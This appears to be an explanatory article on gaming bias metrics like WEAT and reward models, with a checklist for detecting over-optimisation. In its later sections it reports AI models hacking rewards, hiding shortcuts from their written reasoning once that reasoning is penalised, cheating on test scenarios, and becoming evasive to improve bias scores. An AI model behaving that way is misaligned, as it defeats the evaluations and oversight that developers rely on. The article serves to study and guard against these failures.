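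They then tested prompts that mention no race or gender, such as "a photo of a doctor". They started with noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman, and changed the noise to raise the reward. Of the images that did not initially show a White person, 89% did after optimisation with HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. Images that initially showed a White person almost always still did. When Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the reward instead, non-White subjects were more likely to keep their race, which suggests that the shift came from the reward and not just from changing the noise.

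The exact percentages are less certain, because the audit assigned race by comparing each image's CLIP vector with average vectors for photographs of real people. CLIP is one of the audited scorers, and HPS is a modified version of it. An image could therefore move closer to the average CLIP vector for "White" without looking as different to a person.

The shift may come from the scores themselves. On sets of matched faces, HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". For occupations, the scorers tended to score men's faces higher for male-dominated jobs and women's faces higher for female-dominated jobs, much as WEAT's gender scores follow employment figures. A generator optimised for such a score will tend to show the kind of person who usually holds each job, even though the developer only wanted better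 pictures.

Changing the noise does not train the generator, so the audit does not prove that biases end up in a model's weights. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that they do in a video generator. The study examined two collections of human preferences, the reward models trained on them, and the generator before and after training on those rewards. The human preferences strongly favoured White people, the reward models amplified this, and the bias carried over to the videos. Training also made the characters' apparent gender and ethnicity more consistent from frame to frame, which improves the video but makes a stereotyped portrayal more stable. Cai and colleagues also steered the generator the other way by training reward models on data with a deliberately different mix of people.

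Reward models for text have similar problems. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) found that they can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, and that prompting them to adopt a particular group's perspective does not solve this. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found little text resembling African American Language in the public datasets behind a range of reward models, which is one possible cause of bias against dialects.

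WEAT's formula can help find such biases before training starts. Gao and Wan (2022), in *Social Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, applied it to programs that rate a text by comparing it with a reference text. They replaced the cosine between two words with the program's score for the pair, averaged over both orders, and calculated d as usual. BLEURT, one of these programs, associated men's names with careers when tested with short sentences (d = 1.23), but the association reversed with single words (d = −0.82). The result therefore depends on the format as much as it does in SEAT.

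Gao and Wan also tested BLEURT on 340 image captions that mention men. They made a female version of each caption by swapping words, then used BLEURT to score both versions against gender-neutral references. The male version scored higher 94% of the time, though only by 0.012 on average. Since the male version was always the original, part of the difference may come from BLEURT scoring unedited text higher. Also making male versions of captions about women would have separated the two explanations.

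An audit of single words can also be wrong about whole texts. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) tested how reward models respond to African American English. The models scored tokens found only in the dialect higher than those found only in standard American English. With complete texts, every model preferred the dialect on some topics and standard English on others. In one family of reward models, the average gap between dialect and standard English scores went from 0.41 to −0.19 when the underlying Llama model had instruction training, which reversed the preference.

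## How a score can improve while bias remains, and how to check

A reward for low bias is a proxy for how fairly a system portrays and treats people, which a developer cannot compute. Training on the proxy can weaken its connection with fairness. This is Goodhart's law, usually worded "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Charles Goodhart originally made the remark about monetary economics, Keith Hoskin reworded it and Marilyn Strathern popularized it.

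### Four mechanisms

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Each can affect WEAT.

- Regressional: the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets some tall players who play badly. A developer who makes fifty versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest d is partly selecting for luck in the word lists.
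- Extremal: optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation held. In Bordia and Bowman's language models, a light penalty on gender associations made the generated text less biased, but a heavy one made it more biased.
- Causal: as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains, changing the measure may not change the goal if the first doesn't cause the second. Gender scores follow employment figures because both reflect the same society, and editing the vectors does not change who gets hired.
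- Adversarial: someone games the measure. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this on purpose when they made "door" more male or more female than "curtain" by changing the attribute words.

Noise in the measure is not enough to make optimisation harmful. Suppose that a model's measured fairness equals its true fairness plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected true improvement is then the measured improvement multiplied by

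variance of true fairness / (variance of true fairness + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of any measured improvement is real. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of optimising a measure depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and long-tailed errors make the strong form more likely. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a measure which is too high by the same constant for every output still ranks the outputs correctly, so an error of that kind doesn't matter. We therefore need to know which changes to a model lower the WEAT score d without making the model fairer.

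### What the formula permits

For target sets of equal size, splitting the variance as before gives

d = gap / √((gap/2)² + W)

where the gap lies between the two sets' means and W is the variance within the sets. Training can lower d by shrinking the gap, as the developer intends, or by raising W. The table starts from the four-word example used earlier to introduce d. Its last column averages the sizes of the four scores, ignoring their signs.

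| Change | Scores in X | Scores in Y | Gap | d | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10, 0.06 | −0.02, −0.06 | 0.12 | 1.90 | 0.06 |
| more spread | 0.30, −0.14 | 0.18, −0.26 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| cancellation | 0.30, −0.30 | 0.30, −0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| one word moved | −0.14, 0.06 | −0.02, −0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| overshoot | −0.02, −0.06 | 0.10, 0.06 | −0.12 | −1.90 | 0.06 |

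In the second row, the groups are as far apart as before and every word has a stronger association, but d falls by almost three quarters and the p-value rises from 1/6 to 1/3.

Spreading the scores can even be the easiest way to lower d. Suppose training raises the highest score in the original example from 0.10 to 0.11. The name in question is now closer still to the pleasant words, and the gap widens from 0.12 to 0.125. Yet d falls from 1.90 to 1.88, because the standard deviation grows faster than the gap. To see when this happens, we can split the gradient of d (the direction in which small changes to the scores alter d fastest) into a part that changes the gap and a part that changes the spread. The ratio of the spread part to the gap part is

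(gap/2) / √W

In the example, the ratio is 0.06 / 0.02 = 3. It is greater than 1 whenever d is above √2 (about 1.41). Four of the ten GloVe scores from 2017 are clearly above that value, so gradient descent on those scores would at first do more to scatter the words than to bring the groups together. This calculation assumes that every word's score can move freely. In a real model, the scores depend on shared vectors and are constrained by other terms in the loss, so they could change differently.

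Training on the raw gap instead of d avoids this problem but creates another. If every vector has length 1 and we add the same component to each, three units long and at right angles to all the original vectors, every cosine changes from c to (c + 9) / 10. Differences between cosines shrink to a tenth of their size, so the gap falls from 0.12 to 0.012, but the order of the words and d stay the same. A developer who records both the gap and d can detect either problem, because spreading the scores lowers only d, while adding a shared component lowers only the gap.

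Neither the gap nor d detects cancellation. Both are zero in the third row of the table, even though every name there has a strong association. Schröder and colleagues propose that a trustworthy score for a set of words should be zero only if every word in the set is equally close to the two attribute lists. They prove that the association score of a single word meets this requirement and that d does not. *The SAME score* (2022) adds that WEAT can detect only stereotypes that distinguish X from Y. For example, a test that divides names by race may not detect that a model treats older and younger people's names differently.

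A developer who rewards a low signed WEAT effect size d, rather than a d near zero, encourages the opposite stereotype, because d can fall to −2. Penalising the square of d fixes this, but an embedding still gets a perfect score if the biases of individual words cancel out.

Training may also change only the words on the test's lists. A WEAT with four lists of eight words uses 32 of the 2.2 million vectors in the 2017 GloVe file, and moving one of them can be enough to bring d to zero, as the table's fourth row shows. A text generator can also improve its score by avoiding the topic, which was already a worry with the political rewards.

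### Which of these have happened

The idea that training on d can spread the scores has so far only been derived, because no published study seems to have trained a model on d and tracked the spread. The job titles that Schröder and colleagues compared show the same effect without training.

Cancellation in WEAT has also been shown only by derivation, but a published measure of political bias allows similar cancellation. Liu and colleagues calculate "direct bias" by comparing prompts that identify someone as liberal with prompts that identify someone as conservative. For each kind of prompt, they measure how much the model's text varies between, say, male and female names, then subtract one figure from the other. Direct bias is zero whether both figures are 1.5 or both are 0.1. This suits their aim of a model that responds equally to both kinds of prompt, but a reader could easily take the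 zero to mean neutral text.

Researchers have observed the other failures. When Katô and Miyao adjusted vectors using the 2017 lists, the resulting d had no relation to how a coreference system treated men and women in the jobs it was tested on. Gonen and Goldberg could still sort words by gender after hard debiasing. The prompt that asked Sora to avoid stereotypes pushed some occupations past balance into the opposite association. Because this result didn't involve training, it shows that overshooting is possible, but not how often training on a signed score would cause it.

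Debiased embeddings may also improve on one measure but not on a closely related one. Bommasani and Liang scored debiased word embeddings with their own measure, which also uses cosines, and found that debiasing generally failed to reduce bias and sometimes increased it. Their result doesn't establish which measure is right, but it does show that calling the embeddings "less biased" only described their scores on a particular formula.

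The best evidence of avoidance comes from *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested models on BBQ after giving them prompts that warned about bias. BBQ includes ambiguous questions, for which "unknown" is the right answer, and questions that the text answers. The prompts had some success with the ambiguous questions, but the models often became too cautious to choose an answer, which lowered their accuracy. The paper concludes that the improved bias scores gave a false impression. Testing only the ambiguous questions would have missed this problem, because "unknown" is both the evasive answer and the fair one.

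### Over-optimisation in language models

The standard study of the general problem, by Gao and colleagues in 2022, examined how real quality changes as training pushes a learned reward higher. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, using 100,000 pairs of responses that it had labelled. They then optimised a version of GPT-3 against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

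The imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let x be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed these curves:

best-of-n: x(α − βx)
reinforcement learning: x(α − β log x)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at x = α/2β and returns to zero at x = α/β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the score peaks at a KL of 4 and returns to zero at a KL of 16. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

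The formula for regressional errors shows that simple noise cannot make the gold score fall, so training must have produced responses that the imitation systematically overrated. But the gold standard was itself a model, and people might have judged the responses differently.

The same pattern appears in other settings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines with direct preference optimisation, which trains on people's choices without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The model being trained apologised more and more until training collapsed. A bias judge could similarly give high scores to disclaimers.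 The same problem can occur without any training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a prompt change that raised the measured agreement of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected wording. The model became no more precise at finding defects, which was its actual task.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, chose a reward that they knew to be superficial. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the response. Like a WEAT list, such a reward can be computed by counting and comparing words. These are the results on 320 new questions:

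| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| responses with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| correct, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| average length in words | 107 | 193 |

Almost all of the loss comes from missing answers. The model may have learned that answering brings no reward. Or it may have run out of room, because the reward favoured long responses, the answer had to come last, and the limit was 256 tokens. Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet distinguish between these explanations and suggest testing the trained model with a higher limit. The apparent gain in the third row is based on about 35 answers, so it may be due to chance. For anyone who rewards low bias, the useful comparison is between the first and third rows, because a developer who looked only at the answered questions would have thought the model had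 improved.

A penalty can hide the behaviour it targets. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so applying the penalty to the reasoning probably caused the model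 to mention them less.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and it did not involve social bias. But it resembles the case of a developer who penalises stereotyped words, because penalising a visible sign of a behaviour can remove the sign while the behaviour continues. Models still exploit flaws in ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety tests of new models, found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs across 25 scenarios.

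### The case for training on the score anyway

A supporter of association scores can reply that every practical reward is imperfect and that this one has advantages. A test with eight words on each list needs only 256 cosines, so a program can repeat it after every training step. The test needs no annotators, and its score is differentiable, so the program can calculate how each number in each vector should change to lower the score. Developers can already limit over-optimisation by penalising KL divergence or stopping early.

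The first advantage is real. The second matters less than it seems, because the gradient is exact for the effect size d but not for bias, and when d is large, following the gradient mainly increases the spread of the association scores. Even if training needs no annotators, somebody still has to choose the words, which is the source of much of the disagreement, and people are still needed after training.

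The argument about limits could justify using almost any reward, so it needs scrutiny. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. For a given distance from the original model, the penalty did not improve the gold score, and it widened the gap between the imitation's score and the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Sahoo and Shenk also used a KL penalty, with β at 0.02, and the answers still disappeared. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models on programming tasks that they could cheat on. With a KL penalty, a model still learned to cheat, but its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. However, models trained without the penalty showed more misbehaviour of other kinds.

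KL is also a poor safeguard when the reward depends on a few words, because it averages over everything the model writes. Gao and colleagues note that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL. If a model changes its predictions only where a listed name matters, at one token in a thousand, even a divergence of 2 at each of those tokens adds just 0.002 to the average.

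Stopping early works in principle, because the gold score rises before it falls. But the reward keeps improving even after the gold score starts to fall, so a developer can tell when to stop only by checking a held-out measure during training. The reward then reduces how often the developer has to run the more demanding evaluation, but doesn't replace it.

### Checking a model trained on a bias score

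The checks below assume that the developer has kept the original model and compares it with the debiased model on every check. They are listed roughly in order of increasing effort.

1. Held-out words. Before training, divide the target and attribute words at random and keep one part out of the reward, with at least eight words on each held-out list. Afterwards, run WEAT on those words. If d has fallen only on the training words, the model has learned the list. Also print the gap, the spread within each set and the average size of the individual scores. A stable gap with a lower d points to spreading, large individual scores with a d near zero point to cancellation, and a change of sign points to overshooting.

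2. A measure of another kind. Held-out words don't protect against flaws in the formula, because the formula is the same. For a text generator, count how often words for each group occur near the attribute words in a large sample of its writing. Bommasani and Liang do this in spans of three sentences, and leave out spans that mention more than one group. Counting catches changes in the vectors that have no effect on the text, and a sharp drop in the total number of mentions is a sign that the model avoids the topic. Make sure that the second measure really is different. One of Sahoo and Shenk's diagnostic scores turned out to depend almost entirely on length, which was already part of the reward. Another checked whether citations looked plausible, and every case name they extracted after training passed.

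3. A classifier probe. Train a classifier to predict the group from the new vectors, and test it on words it has not seen. Use both a linear one and a small neural network, since some methods hide the information only from linear classifiers. This catches associations that have moved to directions that WEAT doesn't measure. For contextual models, Bommasani and Liang have people read sentences containing a word such as "scientist" and label the group, if any, that each sentence associates with it. They train a linear classifier on the word's vectors and then count its predictions for new sentences. High accuracy does not prove that the model uses the information, and some of it may be factual, so treat the probe as a reason for closer testing and not as a verdict.

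4. Task behaviour by group. Run the system on its real task and calculate the error rates for each group separately. This is the check that catches a lower score with no practical benefit. Count refusals and missing answers separately from wrong answers, and report accuracy both for all questions and for the answered ones. Include questions whose answers are in the text, as BBQ does, because a model that has merely become evasive will fail those.

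5. Blind human ratings. Show people responses from both versions in random order, without saying which is which, and ask how biased each one is and whether it does what the user asked. Raters can notice bland evasions and stereotypes that contain no listed word. They also guard against a judge's habits. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models systematically favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models, so an automatic judge may reward a change of style as if it were a reduction in bias. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a true difference of half a point four times out of five takes about 140 independent ratings of each version. The raters should include members of the groups concerned, who may see things that others miss.

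6. A stopping rule. Write it down before training starts. Save the model at regular intervals, run the first two checks and a small version of the fourth on every saved copy, and stop when the reward has improved over three copies in a row but the held-out results have not. Stop at once if errors or missing answers for any group rise by more than a margin fixed in advance. This catches over-optimisation while a better copy still exists. In Sahoo and Shenk's run, the correlation between the reward and the correctness of the answers stayed near zero, so a rule that watched it would have ended the training early.

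A measure used to decide when to stop training becomes a mild target itself. If twenty saved copies are equally fair and each held-out score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best-scoring copy will appear about 0.19 better than the average by luck alone. The developer should therefore choose a copy using one set of held-out words and test cases, then evaluate it once on another set that played no part in the choice. If the result is disappointing and training resumes, the second set has also influenced development, so the next version needs a new one.
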